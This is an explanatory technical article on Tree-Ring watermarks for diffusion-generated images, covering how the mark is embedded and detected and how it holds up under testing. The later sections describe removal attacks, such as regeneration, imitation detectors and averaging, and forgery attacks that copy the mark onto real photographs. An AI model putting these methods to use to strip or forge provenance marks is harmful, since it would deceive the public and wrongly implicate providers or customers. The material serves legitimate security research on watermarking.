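# Tree-Ring Watermarks: marking AI-generated images through their starting noise

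## The 2023 method: a ring pattern in the starting noise

Tree-Ring is a method of watermarking pictures made by diffusion models, the family of image generators that includes Stable Diffusion and Midjourney. The watermark is a signal that viewers do not notice but a program can detect. Social media companies, news organisations and the firms that run the generators could use it to identify machine-made pictures. A diffusion model starts every picture from an array of random numbers, called the starting noise, and turns it into an image by removing noise step by step. Tree-Ring hides a pattern of concentric rings in the starting noise. To check a picture later, the owner of the generator runs the model backwards to estimate the starting noise and looks for the rings in it.

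Wen, Kirchenbauer and colleagues at the University of Maryland described the method in *Tree-Ring Watermarks* (2023). The machine-learning conference NeurIPS published the paper the same year under the slightly different title *Tree-Rings Watermarks*.

Until then, researchers had mostly thought of a watermark as a small change to a finished picture. Stable Diffusion shipped with a watermark of this kind, which alters chosen frequencies in the image. Other groups trained one neural network to make the change and a second to read it. Stable Signature, also from 2023, retrained the last stage of the generator so that the model produces pictures that are already marked. In all of these methods, the signal is a faint change to the pixels. Lee and Cho (2026), in *Diffusion-Generated Image Watermarking*, point out that editing tools based on diffusion models redraw the picture, which tends to remove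 changes that have little to do with what the picture shows.

Tree-Ring puts a pattern in the starting noise and doesn't edit the finished picture. The noise influences where things appear in a scene, so the pattern slightly changes the layout, which is why the field calls this a semantic watermark. Wen and colleagues describe it as the first truly invisible watermark, arguing that nothing is added to the image and the result looks like any other random sample for the same prompt. That seems fair for a single picture, but the distribution over many pictures shifts a little, and a detector needs some such shift to work.

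### From noise to picture and back

To train a diffusion model, engineers take real images, mix each with a known amount of random noise, and teach a neural network to estimate the noise in the mixture. Write $x_0$ for the clean image, $x_t$ for the mixture at step $t$, and $\epsilon$ for the noise. Then

$$x_t = s_t\,x_0 + n_t\,\epsilon, \qquad s_t^2 + n_t^2 = 1,$$

where the weight of the image, $s_t$, falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as $t$ grows, and the weight of the noise, $n_t$, rises from nearly 0 to nearly 1. Generation runs the other way, from pure noise $x_T$ down to a picture $x_0$.

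Early samplers added fresh randomness at every step, which made the route from noise to picture impossible to retrace. Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, showed that the same trained network also works with the added randomness set to zero. Their sampler, DDIM, uses the network's noise estimate $\epsilon_\theta(x_t)$ to guess the finished picture, then mixes a smaller dose of the estimated noise back in:

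$$\hat x_0 = \frac{x_t - n_t\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t)}{s_t}, \qquad x_{t-1} = s_{t-1}\,\hat x_0 + n_{t-1}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t).$$

The steps involve no randomness, so the same starting noise, prompt and settings always give the same picture. They also approximately solve a differential equation that can be solved in either direction.

Following it from the picture back to the noise is called inversion. It uses the same update with $t+1$ in place of $t-1$:

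$$x_{t+1} = s_{t+1}\,\hat x_0 + n_{t+1}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t).$$

This inversion is only approximate. An exact reversal would need the network's noise estimate at $x_{t+1}$, but $x_{t+1}$ is what the step is computing. Inversion therefore uses the estimate at $x_t$, which works if neighbouring steps are similar. The errors can add up over many steps.

Stable Diffusion does all this on a compressed version of the image. A pair of networks called an autoencoder compresses the picture into a smaller array (the latent) and expands it again at the end. *Detection Limits and Statistical Separability of Tree Ring Watermarks* (Umrajkar and Singh, 2025) gives the latent's size for the 512-pixel Stable Diffusion 2.1 model as 4 channels of 64 by 64. That is 16,384 numbers, compared with 786,432 for the picture. The starting noise has the same shape as the latent, and the watermark goes into that noise.

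The method also uses the Fourier transform, which rewrites an array as a sum of waves. A 64 by 64 channel becomes 4,096 complex coefficients, one per wave, each giving the wave's strength and the position of its crests. By convention, the broad, slow waves (the low frequencies) sit in the middle of the transformed array. The Fourier transform of Gaussian noise (independent draws from a bell curve) is also Gaussian noise, so a pattern in the coefficients that resembles Gaussian noise leaves the starting noise similar to the diffusion model's usual input. Wen and colleagues chose the Fourier transform partly for this reason, because a pattern written directly into the noise could become visible in the picture.

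### Writing the key

The embedding takes five steps:

1. Draw an array of Gaussian noise, as for any picture.
2. Take the Fourier transform of one of its channels.
3. Overwrite the coefficients inside a disc around the centre with a secret pattern, the key.
4. Transform back, keeping only the real part of the result.
5. Generate the picture from this array in the usual way.

Write $M$ for the disc, $k^*$ for the key, $z$ for the fresh noise in the chosen channel, and $\mathbf{1}_M$ for a mask that is 1 on the disc and 0 elsewhere. With $\mathcal{F}$ for the Fourier transform, steps 2 to 4 turn $z$ into

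$$x_T = \mathrm{Re}\,\mathcal{F}^{-1}\bigl(\mathbf{1}_M\,k^* + (1-\mathbf{1}_M)\,\mathcal{F}(z)\bigr).$$

With the usual transform of a 64 by 64 array, the real and imaginary parts of each coefficient have a standard deviation of about 45, and the key's values must be of similar size. The coefficients outside the disc are new for each picture, so the generator still produces varied images. The method needs no training and adds negligible computing time.

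A larger disc carries a stronger mark but disturbs the noise more. Wen and colleagues used a radius of 10 in their main experiments, and in a separate comparison they judged 16 a reasonable balance.

The paper compares three kinds of key. An all-zero key is meant to withstand shifts, crops and changes of scale, because these mostly multiply or move coefficients, and zeros stay zero. But it is the least like Gaussian noise, and because only one such key exists, it can't be used to tell one model from another. A random key is a fixed draw of Gaussian noise that goes into every picture. It disturbs the generator least and has endless versions, but any edit that moves the coefficients scrambles it. The ring key, which gives the method its name, assigns each ring around the centre one constant value drawn from a Gaussian distribution. It is a compromise between the other two, and it held up best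 on average in the paper's tests.

The key uses rings because rotating an array rotates its Fourier transform by the same angle, and a set of rings looks the same when turned about its common centre. The key should therefore read the same before and after a rotation. Changing the brightness by adding a constant to every pixel affects only the coefficient at the very centre of the transform. Rings protect the key less well against scaling, since enlarging an image shrinks its spectrum and pulls every ring inward.

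However, the theorem is about rotating the array that holds the rings, but people rotate the finished picture, and an autoencoder and some fifty steps of a neural network lie between the two. Wen and colleagues remark that the invariance "curiously" seems to carry over, and they test this but don't prove it. A reproduction by Hwang and colleagues, *Invisible Watermarks* (2024), got much worse results on rotated pictures than the original paper did. Hwang and colleagues' explanation is that rotating the pixels does not necessarily rotate the latent.

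*RingID* (Ci, Yang and colleagues, 2024) found more mundane causes in the implementation. The rings were centred at (31, 32), one position off the Fourier centre at (32, 32). The grid is also so coarse that the rings are jagged and not quite round. When transformed back into the noise array, the ring pattern concentrates its energy in the four corners, which rotating the picture pushes out of the frame.

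### The lost imaginary part

Step 4 above hides a further problem. The diffusion model accepts only real numbers, and an array of real numbers has a constrained Fourier transform. For an array of $M$ by $N$ numbers,

$$F[M-k,\,N-l] = \overline{F[k,l]}.$$

The bar stands for the complex conjugate, which flips the sign of the imaginary part. Coefficients on opposite sides of the centre must therefore be conjugates of each other, a property called Hermitian symmetry. The original ring key breaks this symmetry because a ring with the constant value $a+bi$ has the imaginary part $+b$ on both sides of the centre, while the symmetry requires $+b$ on one side and $-b$ on the other.

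The inverse transform of such a key has an imaginary part, which the original method discards. In the spectrum, this replaces each coefficient with the average of itself and the conjugate of the coefficient at the opposite frequency. A centred ring has the same value, $a+bi$, at opposite frequencies, so the average of $a+bi$ and $a-bi$ is $a$, and the imaginary half of the key never reaches the picture. Lee and Cho (2025) show the same effect in *Semantic Watermarking Reinvented*, with images of the spectrum in which the real part is distorted and the imaginary part is nearly empty.

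The loss also helps detection. In the supplement to *RingID*, Ci and colleagues derive that it halves the expected energy in the disc, and that this alone multiplies the average distance to the key by $\sqrt{3}/2$, a reduction of about 13%, even when the patterns don't match. They then put fresh random noise into the disc for every picture, so that there was no shared key. The distance still separated marked from unmarked pictures, with an average AUC of 0.90 over unedited and edited images. (AUC is the chance that a random marked picture scores higher than a random unmarked one.) A fixed random key had reached 0.92 in the original paper. So a good part of what a simple distance detects is the drop in energy, which doesn't depend on the key.

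Lee and Cho fix this by giving the spectrum conjugate symmetry from the start. They write the key freely into one half and fill the other half with the mirrored conjugates. Four coefficients are their own mirror images, so their imaginary parts must be zero. The inverse transform is then real, and none of the key is lost.

Their measurements suggest that the lost half mattered. With the threshold set to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked pictures, they detected 65% of pictures marked with the original key, averaged over unedited and edited ones. Ignoring the empty imaginary part at detection raised this to 81%, and the repaired version reached 97%. The rise from 65% to 81% is better evidence of the lost half's effect, because only the way the key was read changed. The repaired version also confines the key to the central 44 by 44 part of the latent and adds a second key in another channel. Lee and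 Cho concede in their 2026 article that, because of the central region, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of symmetry.

### Finding the key again

To check a picture of unknown origin, the owner compresses it to a latent, inverts the diffusion process to estimate the starting noise, takes the Fourier transform of that estimate, and examines the coefficients in the disc. Comparing against a stored copy of each picture's starting noise would avoid some of these steps, but Lee, Zhang and colleagues consider it infeasible at scale to keep such records for every image (*Rethinking Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks in Black-Box Settings*, 2026).

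The owner usually does not know the prompt, the number of steps, or the guidance scale (the setting for how closely the picture follows the prompt). Wen and colleagues therefore invert with an empty prompt, which adds little error. For unedited Stable Diffusion 2.1 pictures, Umrajkar and Singh measured a relative error in the recovered noise of 0.345 without the prompt and 0.338 with it. The key is still detectable despite this error of about a third.

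The simplest detector computes the average distance between the key and the recovered coefficients,

$$d = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i\in M}\bigl|k^*_i - \mathcal{F}(x'_T)_i\bigr|,$$

where $x'_T$ is the estimated noise and $|M|$ the number of coefficients in the disc. It flags the picture if $d$ falls below a threshold, which the owner tunes on marked and unmarked examples.

Wen and colleagues also wanted a number that means something on its own: how likely is a match this good by accident? Inversion turns any picture into something close to Gaussian noise, whether or not the picture came from the model. Writing $y$ for the recovered coefficients in the disc, they take as null hypothesis

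$$H_0:\; y \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\,\sigma^2 I_{\mathbb{C}}),$$

which says that the disc contains ordinary complex Gaussian noise and no key. They estimate the variance $\sigma^2$ from the picture itself, as the average of $|y_i|^2$, and compute the score

$$\eta = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_{i\in M}|k^*_i - y_i|^2.$$

Under the null hypothesis this is a sum of squares of normal variables whose means are not zero, because the key shifts each of them. Such a sum follows a noncentral chi-squared distribution. Its shape depends on the number of terms (the degrees of freedom) and on the noncentrality $\lambda = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_i |k^*_i|^2$, which measures the total shift. The p-value is the probability that this distribution gives a score of $\eta$ or less:

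$$p = \Pr\bigl(\chi^2_{|M|,\lambda} \le \eta \,\big|\, H_0\bigr).$$

A small p-value means that the recovered coefficients lie closer to the key than noise plausibly would. Dividing by the picture's own variance also removes most of the benefit of the energy dip, so this test depends more on the pattern itself than the plain distance does. The test does not work for the all-zero key, because the recovered variance in a marked picture is then close to zero, and dividing by it makes the p-values far too large.

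A disc of radius 10 holds 317 of the latent's 16,384 coefficients, about 2%. The paper's formula counts each complex coefficient once. Tamim, Toufique and Islam (2026) ran the released code and report in *Forging Tree-Ring* that it counts real and imaginary parts separately, which gives 634 degrees of freedom. Suppose, for illustration, that the noncentrality $\lambda$ is also 634. It differs from picture to picture, but it takes this value if the key's values are on average as large as the noise in the picture under test. A noncentral chi-squared variable then has mean $634+634=1{,}268$ and variance $2(634+2\cdot 634)=3{,}804$, so an unmarked picture should score about 1,268, with a standard deviation of about 62. A score of 950 is about five standard deviations below that, and the chance of an unmarked picture scoring so low is well under one in a million. A perfect copy of the key would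 score zero, but the original ring key cannot reach zero even in a fresh picture, because half of it is missing.

The noncentral chi-squared distribution is an approximation in practice, although Wen and colleagues call it exact. The variance in the formula comes from the same coefficients that it then rescales. The 634 coefficients are also not independent, because the latent is real and its coefficients therefore come in mirrored pairs. The effect is visible in the calibration that Tamim and colleagues used for Stable Diffusion XL, a later model. To flag 1% of unmarked pictures as marked, they had to set the threshold at a p-value of 0.026, instead of the 0.01 an exact test would need. The error is on the cautious side there, but an owner who wants a particular false positive rate should measure it on unmarked pictures rather than rely on the formula.

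### The threat model

The paper explains its security problem through two characters. Gene owns the diffusion model and lets people generate pictures through an interface that adds the watermark. Fiona, the "Forger", generates a picture there, edits it heavily to escape detection, and later uses it for a prohibited purpose while claiming it as her own work. Gene then has to decide whether the edited picture came from his model. He has the model and the key but does not know Fiona's prompt or settings.

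Fiona's edits are common image manipulations such as rotation, cropping, compression, blur and noise, and in the paper's own tests the ring key withstood them far better than earlier marks did. What she attempts is now called removal. Forgery now means the opposite, getting the detector to accept a picture that the marked generator never produced. Wen and colleagues do not consider this kind of forgery, and their p-value does not protect against it. The null hypothesis is that any resemblance to the key is a coincidence, so if someone has deliberately copied the pattern into a picture, as later researchers managed to do, the p-value should be tiny.

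### Limits that the paper admits

One of the three limits that Wen and colleagues name is the method's dependence on DDIM. Detection is only as good as the inversion, and they expected to have to adapt the method if generators moved to other samplers. Many generators have since moved, including FLUX.1-dev, a rectified-flow model, which learns nearly straight paths between noise and image. Umrajkar and Singh put the Tree-Ring key into FLUX.1-dev and could still tell marked from unmarked pictures if nobody had edited them, but blur or added noise made the two much harder to tell apart. They attribute this to the design of rectified-flow models, which favours fast generation over a path that can be retraced.

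Another limit is that only the model's owner can check for the mark, since inversion needs the model's parameters. The paper presents this as partly an advantage, because an attacker cannot test whether an edit has removed the mark. But a newspaper or a rival platform has to ask the owner to check an image, or use a service that the owner provides. The advantage also seems weaker for a model whose parameters are public, such as Stable Diffusion, because anyone can run the inversion and only the key remains secret.

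The paper also leaves open how many different keys the method can support, and whether every user of a generator could have their own. A year later, Ci and colleagues found that the original design supports very few. They tested whether the detector could pick the right key from a list, using unedited pictures. It was right 79% of the time with 32 keys on the list, and 20% of the time with 2,048. Ring values from a Gaussian distribution are often too close together to tell apart, and the energy dip doesn't help because every key causes the same one. Their redesign, RingID, gives each ring one of two well-separated values, so eleven rings yield $2^{11}=2{,}048$ keys. With a second key of random noise in another channel, the detector identified the right key in every unedited picture.

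## Tests of whether the mark survives editing and removal

### The 2023 results

Wen and colleagues tested Tree-Ring on Stable Diffusion 2 and on a smaller model trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They averaged the results over five runs, each with 1,000 marked and 1,000 unmarked pictures. They edited the pictures in six ways: rotation by 75°, strong JPEG compression, random cropping and rescaling, blur, added noise, and random brightness changes.

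For comparison, the researchers applied the same edits to pictures with post-hoc watermarks, which are added after the picture is made. These included DwtDct, a frequency mark of the type shipped with Stable Diffusion, and RivaGAN, which uses trained neural networks to write and read the mark. The table gives the AUC for each method on Stable Diffusion. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Edit | Tree-Ring (ring key) | RivaGAN | DwtDct |
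|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.974 |
| Rotation | 0.935 | 0.173 | 0.596 |
| JPEG compression | 0.999 | 0.981 | 0.492 |
| Cropping and rescaling | 0.961 | 0.999 | 0.640 |
| Blur | 0.999 | 0.974 | 0.503 |
| Noise | 0.944 | 0.888 | 0.293 |
| Brightness | 0.983 | 0.963 | 0.519 |
| Average | 0.975 | 0.854 | 0.574 |

Tree-Ring has the best average, but most of its lead over RivaGAN comes from rotation. Without that row the averages are 0.981 and 0.967.

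AUC also overstates how well all of these methods work, because it covers every possible threshold, including ones that would flag half of all unmarked pictures. With the threshold set to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked pictures, the average detection rate was 69.4% for Tree-Ring's ring key, 44.8% for RivaGAN and 9.2% for DwtDct. Tree-Ring's average includes the unedited pictures, all of which it detected, and its rate on edited pictures alone works out at about 64%.

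At this threshold the ring key also loses its advantage over the all-zero key, which scored 0.715, and the random key, which scored 0.702. The differences are within the margin of error.

The watermark had little effect on image quality. Wen and colleagues measured quality with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which runs a set of generated images and a set of real ones through an image-recognition network and compares the average and spread of the network's responses. A lower FID means the generated images look more like the real ones. The ring key raised FID from 25.29 to 25.93, while RivaGAN lowered it to 24.51. A watermark is unlikely to make pictures more realistic, so differences of this size probably mean little.

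The mark is invisible only because a viewer has no unmarked original to compare the picture with. Two pictures made from the same prompt and the same random draw, one with the key and one without, differ noticeably in layout. *Invisible Watermarks* quotes earlier measurements that put the average pixel distance between such pairs at 117.6 for Tree-Ring and 17.4 for StegaStamp, a post-hoc mark designed to survive in printed photographs. Tree-Ring therefore changes the picture far more than an ordinary watermark does, though nobody would recognise the change as a watermark. It also can't mark an existing picture, such as a photograph, without changing what the picture shows.

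### Rotation and cropping

Rotation is the best test of the design, since surviving it is the main reason for using rings. Hwang and colleagues repeated the test with 5,000 marked and 5,000 unmarked pictures in *Invisible Watermarks*, a course project at Carnegie Mellon University. They matched the original results on unedited pictures and came close on blurred ones, but on rotated pictures their AUC was 0.463, which is no better than guessing, compared with 0.935 in the original. The result persisted when they moved the key to other channels and changed the sampler and the version of Stable Diffusion.

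This fits their explanation that rotating an image does not necessarily rotate its latent. The autoencoder and the diffusion model were trained on mostly upright images, and nothing in their design ensures that the latent turns by the same angle as the image.

Ci and colleagues similarly infer that the ring pattern itself cannot handle rotation or cropping, because they found that the energy drop from the key's lost imaginary part helps most with pictures edited in these ways. The test in which the detector must pick the right key from a list supports this, since the energy drop doesn't help there. With 32 keys on the list, the original method chose correctly for 2% of rotated pictures and 4% of cropped ones, compared with 3% for random guessing. It chose correctly for 42% of compressed pictures and 61% of blurred ones.

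RingID also corrects the flaws that made the original rings fragile under rotation, chiefly by moving the pattern's energy from the corners of the noise array to the centre. With 2,048 keys, it identified the right one for 86% of rotated pictures, and this fell to zero when only the move to the centre was removed. The move tends to produce circular artefacts in the middle of the picture, so Ci and colleagues weaken the pattern slightly to suppress them. RingID identified the right key for only 8% of cropped pictures, because enlarging a cropped picture still shifts the rings inward.

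In *On the Intrinsic Limited Robustness of Latent-Based Watermarking*, Yeh, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested both methods with StirMark, an older benchmark for watermarks, using 1,000 marked and 1,000 unmarked pictures. They checked only whether a mark was present. The table shows some of their detection rates at 1% false positives.

| Edit | Tree-Ring | RingID |
|---|---|---|
| Heaviest JPEG compression tested | 93.6% | 100% |
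| Crop 5% off | 100% | 100% |
| Crop 10% off | 10.7% | 10.3% |
| Crop 25% off | 33.3% | 1.2% |
| Rotate by 2° | 100% | 100% |
| Rotate by 5° | 55.0% | 60.5% |
| Rotate by 45° | 19.2% | 0.2% |
| Rotate by 90° | 99.5% | 100% |

Tree-Ring's AUC at 45° was 0.87 in this test, so the original figure of 0.935 at 75° is believable, and Hwang and colleagues' result looks unusually low. But the detection rate at 45° was only 19%. For an owner who wants few false alarms, the mark does not reliably survive a tilt of 5°.

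The results in the RingID column are harder to reconcile with earlier work, because Ci and colleagues had reported a perfect AUC for rotated pictures. One possible reason is that the two papers' rotation tests cropped the pictures differently. Rotating a picture by 45° leaves blank corners, and a tool that trims them also crops the image. Both marks survived a 90° rotation, which leaves no blank corners.

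### Inversion as the weak point

Yeh and colleagues argue that these failures are inherent in any mark that an owner must recover by inversion. Take a latent $x_0$ and a slightly edited version $\tilde x_0$, and follow both back to their estimated noise, $x_T$ and $\tilde x_T$. In the notation used above, where $n_t$ is the weight of the noise at step $t$, their bound is

$$\|x_T - \tilde x_T\| \;\le\; \frac{n_T}{n_0}\,\|x_0 - \tilde x_0\|.$$

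Since $n_T$ is close to 1 and $n_0$ is close to 0, the factor is large, and a small edit can greatly change the recovered noise. But an edit reaches this worst-case bound only if the network treats the whole change as noise. The same formulas imply that a change the network treats as picture content shrinks during inversion.

They then ask when detection is certain to succeed. Let $R$ be the largest distance from the key that the detector accepts, and $r$ an allowance for the errors that occur even without an edit. Let $L$ measure how far the edit can stretch the difference between two pictures, and $A$ the worst-case amplification by generation and inversion together. The detector is then sure to find the mark if

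$$(1+L)\,A\,r \;\le\; R.$$

When $A$ is large, only mild edits meet the condition, and an owner who wants fewer false positives must choose a smaller $R$, which makes the condition even harder to meet. But the condition is sufficient, not necessary, so a picture that fails it may still pass the detector, and many of the edited pictures in the StirMark tests probably do.

In their measurements, unedited pictures with a Tree-Ring mark already had an average distance of 53.7, about 70% of the 77.1 threshold for 1% false positives. Using more inversion steps barely reduced this distance. Some of it must come from the half of the key that the original method throws away. RingID, which keeps its whole pattern, averaged only 25.6 against a threshold of 73.0.

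An owner can give the mark more margin against editing by strengthening the pattern, which moves marked noise further from ordinary noise. Yeh and colleagues conclude that this shift makes such marks robust but also lowers image quality. When they doubled the strength of RingID's pattern, the gap between marked and unmarked pictures widened, but FID rose from 45 to 429, which means the pictures were ruined. Their baseline is higher than the 26 that Ci and colleagues reported for RingID, so only the change is meaningful. The result doesn't rule out a better compromise at smaller increases.

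From this they argue for post-hoc marks. A program can write and read such a mark without running a diffusion model in either direction, so nothing amplifies the edit. The designer can also directly limit the damage to the picture. They call further work on latent-based marks "mathematically counterproductive". But they did not run the post-hoc methods they recommend through the same tests, so the comparison rests on the theory.

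They concede that the theory's assumptions may not hold in practice. It assumes that DDIM can be inverted exactly and that the network is an ideal denoiser, always returning the best average guess of the clean image. The proof also assumes that the distribution of noisy images is log-concave, which roughly means that it has a single peak. That seems doubtful for a model that generates images of very different subjects. The measurements don't depend on these assumptions, and they seem to me the stronger part of the paper.

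### Deliberate removal

Pictures get rotated, cropped and compressed in ordinary use, but someone may also try to remove the mark deliberately. Lin and Juarez (2025), in *A Crack in the Bark*, point out that removing the mark only makes sense for an attacker who lacks the provider's model, since anyone who has it can generate unmarked pictures. In the interesting tests, therefore, the attacker can request marked pictures but cannot see inside the generator.

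In a regeneration attack, a different, publicly available model redraws the picture, which tends to erase faint changes to the pixels. Zhao and colleagues proposed these attacks in 2023 and found them effective against pixel-level marks such as Stable Signature, but had limited success against Tree-Ring. This is probably because Tree-Ring is a semantic watermark, which affects the picture's layout, and redrawing preserves the layout.

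An, Ding and colleagues (2024) reached a less favorable conclusion in *WAVES*, a benchmark co-authored by two of Tree-Ring's inventors, Wen and Goldstein. It applies 26 attacks to three watermarks and allows only 0.1% false positives, a tenth of the rate in the original tests. The table gives detection rates averaged over the attack strengths they tried.

| Attack | Tree-Ring | Stable Signature | StegaStamp |
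|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 37.5% | 59.4% | 35.7% |
| Regeneration | 61.2% | 0.1% | 94.3% |
| Repeated regeneration | 44.3% | 0.0% | 90.9% |
| Disturbing the latent, using the generator's own autoencoder | 44.8% | 99.8% | 100% |

Tree-Ring survived regeneration far better than Stable Signature, but the attack still removed more than a third of its marks. Repeating the attack removed more marks and visibly damaged the pictures.

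The last row shows a weakness particular to Tree-Ring. Its detector first compresses the picture with the generator's autoencoder, so a change that viewers hardly notice can disrupt the rest of the detection process if it strongly alters the latent. At the highest strengths, detection fell almost to zero. The attacker needs the generator's autoencoder to achieve this. With other encoders, average detection stayed between 89% and 95%. Stable Signature and StegaStamp were barely affected, probably because their detectors do not use the generator's autoencoder.

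StegaStamp was the most robust of the three overall, which gives some support to Yeh and colleagues' case for post-hoc marks. But StegaStamp can leave visible artefacts, and Stable Signature's collapse shows that avoiding inversion does not guarantee robustness.

Lin and Juarez built a more precise attack on Tree-Ring. Their attacker needs marked pictures, which any customer can request, a collection of ordinary photographs, and the autoencoder that the generator uses. Companies often publish the autoencoder or use an existing public one, because training their own costs more. A fixed key leaves a consistent trace in the latent, so an imitation detector can learn to recognise marked pictures without the key. The attacker can then change mainly the features that reveal the mark.

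On Stable Diffusion 2.1, the attack changed the pictures very little but cut the real detector's AUC from 0.993 to 0.153 and its detection rate at 1% false positives from 96.8% to 3.9%. An AUC so far below 0.5 means that the detector usually rated attacked pictures as less likely to be marked than pictures that never had a mark. Reversing the detector would not help the owner, because it would then miss marked pictures that nobody had attacked.

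The result depends heavily on which autoencoder the attacker uses. A fine-tuned relative of the right one lowered the detection rate to 12.5% but damaged the pictures more. An autoencoder of a different design lowered it only to 48.6%, about the same as the 48.5% that Lin and Juarez got by altering the pixels without an autoencoder. An attacker without the right autoencoder can therefore still remove about half of the marks, a much worse result for Tree-Ring than *WAVES* had found for a similar pixel-based attack. Averaging many marked pictures can also remove marks, as can an attack by Müller and colleagues that Tamim and colleagues later reproduced. Both techniques are mainly relevant to forgery, which the next section covers.

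### False alarms when marks are rare

Lin and Juarez also raise a problem that exists even if nobody tries to remove the mark. Most tests use equal numbers of marked and unmarked pictures, but on a public platform most pictures would be unmarked. Suppose 1 picture in 100 carries the mark, and the detector finds 96.8% of marked pictures and wrongly flags 1% of the others. Among 10,000 pictures, it flags about 97 marked ones and 99 unmarked ones, so roughly half of the pictures it flags are unmarked.

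A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more marks. Lin and Juarez estimate that, even if 1 picture in 10 were marked, an owner who wanted high precision would have to miss about half of the marked pictures. They advise against deploying the method for this reason. The problem is more serious for a platform that labels millions of uploads, which needs a very low false positive rate, than for an owner who checks a few suspicious pictures, because a much higher share of those pictures are marked.

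### Proposed defences

The quickest defence that Lin and Juarez propose is using a private autoencoder, and *WAVES* also warns against public ones. A private autoencoder gives up some of the savings that made shared ones attractive, and tests with mismatched autoencoders suggest that it would weaken the attack but not stop it.

A deeper fix would make marked latents statistically indistinguishable from unmarked ones, so that an attacker could not train an imitation detector. Lin and Juarez would like such schemes to rest on cryptographic assumptions, because a new attack may defeat a mark that has only survived known ones. Making the latents indistinguishable is in tension with Yeh and colleagues' finding that robustness comes from shifting the distribution. A larger shift helps the mark survive edits but also makes it easier for an attacker to detect.

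Owners could also change keys regularly and limit how many pictures a customer can collect under each one. They could train the detector on attacked pictures too, though Lin and Juarez note that such defences have often failed once attackers adapted.

Both papers suggest putting several different marks in each picture, so that an attacker has to defeat all of them. But marks can interfere with each other. Hwang and colleagues concluded that adding StegaStamp to Tree-Ring pictures would disturb the latent enough to hide the rings. They therefore trained another network to remove StegaStamp before running the Tree-Ring detector, but in *Invisible Watermarks* they report only a slight improvement from doing so.

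## Tests of whether the mark can be copied onto other images

Someone who can forge a mark can pass off a real photograph as AI-generated, or blame a provider for a harmful picture it didn't make. In *Black-Box Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks for Diffusion Models*, Müller, Lukovnikov and colleagues (2024) illustrate this by copying the mark from a customer's picture of a diving cat onto a photograph of the moon landing. The provider would then mistake the photograph for one of its own images and, if the mark identifies customers, blame the owner of the cat picture.

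Robustness tests don't measure the risk that someone will copy the mark onto another image. They measure how often the mark survives editing, and their false positive rates come from unmarked pictures that nobody has tampered with. Tamim and colleagues point out that a claim about where a picture came from depends on false positives. If other people can forge the mark, it is therefore useless as evidence, even if it survives every edit.

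### A pattern shared by many pictures

Tree-Ring's simplest use puts the same key into every picture. Yang, Ci and colleagues, in *Can Simple Averaging Defeat Modern Watermarks?* (2024), showed that this leaves a common trace in the pixels. Suppose that each marked picture $x_i$ consists of its own content $c_i$ plus a shared pattern $r$. The average of $n$ pictures is then

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i \;=\; r + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i.$$

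An attacker who has $n$ pictures marked with the same key can average them without having the key or the generator. The pictures' contents differ, so they blur into a nearly featureless average, and what remains of them shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. The pattern stays because it is the same in every picture, and the attacker can find it by comparing the result with an average of ordinary photographs. The attacker can then subtract the pattern from a marked picture to remove the mark, or add it to another picture to forge one.

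The shared pattern in Tree-Ring pictures is a faint set of ripples spreading from the corners, where *RingID* had found the energy of the rings in the noise array. The ripples' Fourier transform looks almost identical to the key. Yang and colleagues therefore ask whether marks in the starting noise are really semantic. At least part of this one passes straight through the generator and becomes a fixed pattern in the pixels, much like an ordinary post-hoc watermark.

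With the threshold at 1% false positives, the detector accepted every forged picture, even when the pattern was averaged from only five marked pictures. Removal was nearly as successful, leaving 8% to 14% of marks detectable. Averaging a small collection left visible traces of its pictures in the results, and most of these traces disappeared only with more than 100 pictures. With 500, the forgeries were about as close to the key as genuinely marked pictures, and no threshold could separate them.

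Müller and colleagues repeated the averaging attack on four generators. Using ten marked pictures, the detector accepted 100% of the forgeries on two generators and 69% and 63% on the others, but the forgeries were visibly distorted. Copying the mark without distortions that a viewer would notice takes hundreds of marked pictures.

Marks that adapt to each picture, such as RivaGAN and Stable Signature, resisted averaging in Yang and colleagues' tests. For marks with fixed patterns, they suggest using several keys. When the attacker's collection contained pictures with three different keys, the detector's AUC after removal rose from below 0.2 to above 0.7. They say this only mitigates the problem, and they did not test it against forgery. Giving each customer a separate key would also help, because anyone who averaged pictures from their own account would forge a mark that identifies them.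 But the original ring design supports few keys that a detector can reliably tell apart.

### One picture and an unrelated model

The attack by Müller and colleagues needs only one marked picture, which can be somebody else's, and a proxy model that anyone can download. Inversion is roughly right even with a different model from the one that made the picture, so the starting noise that the proxy recovers still contains much of the key. A new picture generated from that noise also contains it, whatever the prompt. In a second version, the attacker alters an existing photograph so that it inverts to similar noise.

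They used Stable Diffusion 2.1 as the proxy and attacked four generators. One, SD2.1-Anime, was their own retrained version of the proxy. The others were Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), PixArt-Σ and FLUX.1. The last two have a different type of network from the proxy. The table shows how often the Tree-Ring detector accepted the forgeries at a 1% false positive rate. In the three-try column, a forgery counts as successful if at least one of three new pictures passes.

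| Generator | New picture, one try | New picture, three tries | Existing photo, one marked picture | Existing photo, average of 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD2.1-Anime | 89.6% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| SDXL | 96.8% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| PixArt-Σ | 87.5% | 99% | 84% | 93% |
| FLUX.1 | 12.8% | 35% | 23% | 90% |

If each try has a 12.8% chance of success, at least one of three independent tries would succeed about 34% of the time, so the rise to 35% on FLUX.1 probably reflects the extra tries and not better forgeries. Müller and colleagues argue that even this rate is enough to discredit the mark. An attacker without access to the detector would not know which pictures had passed, but could publish all of them.

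Averaging reached 90% on FLUX.1. Because it adds the pattern to existing photographs, the fair comparison is with the 23% for a single marked picture, which is still far lower. Averaging needs thousands of pictures to add the pattern cleanly, but it does not depend on how well a proxy imitates the provider's model.

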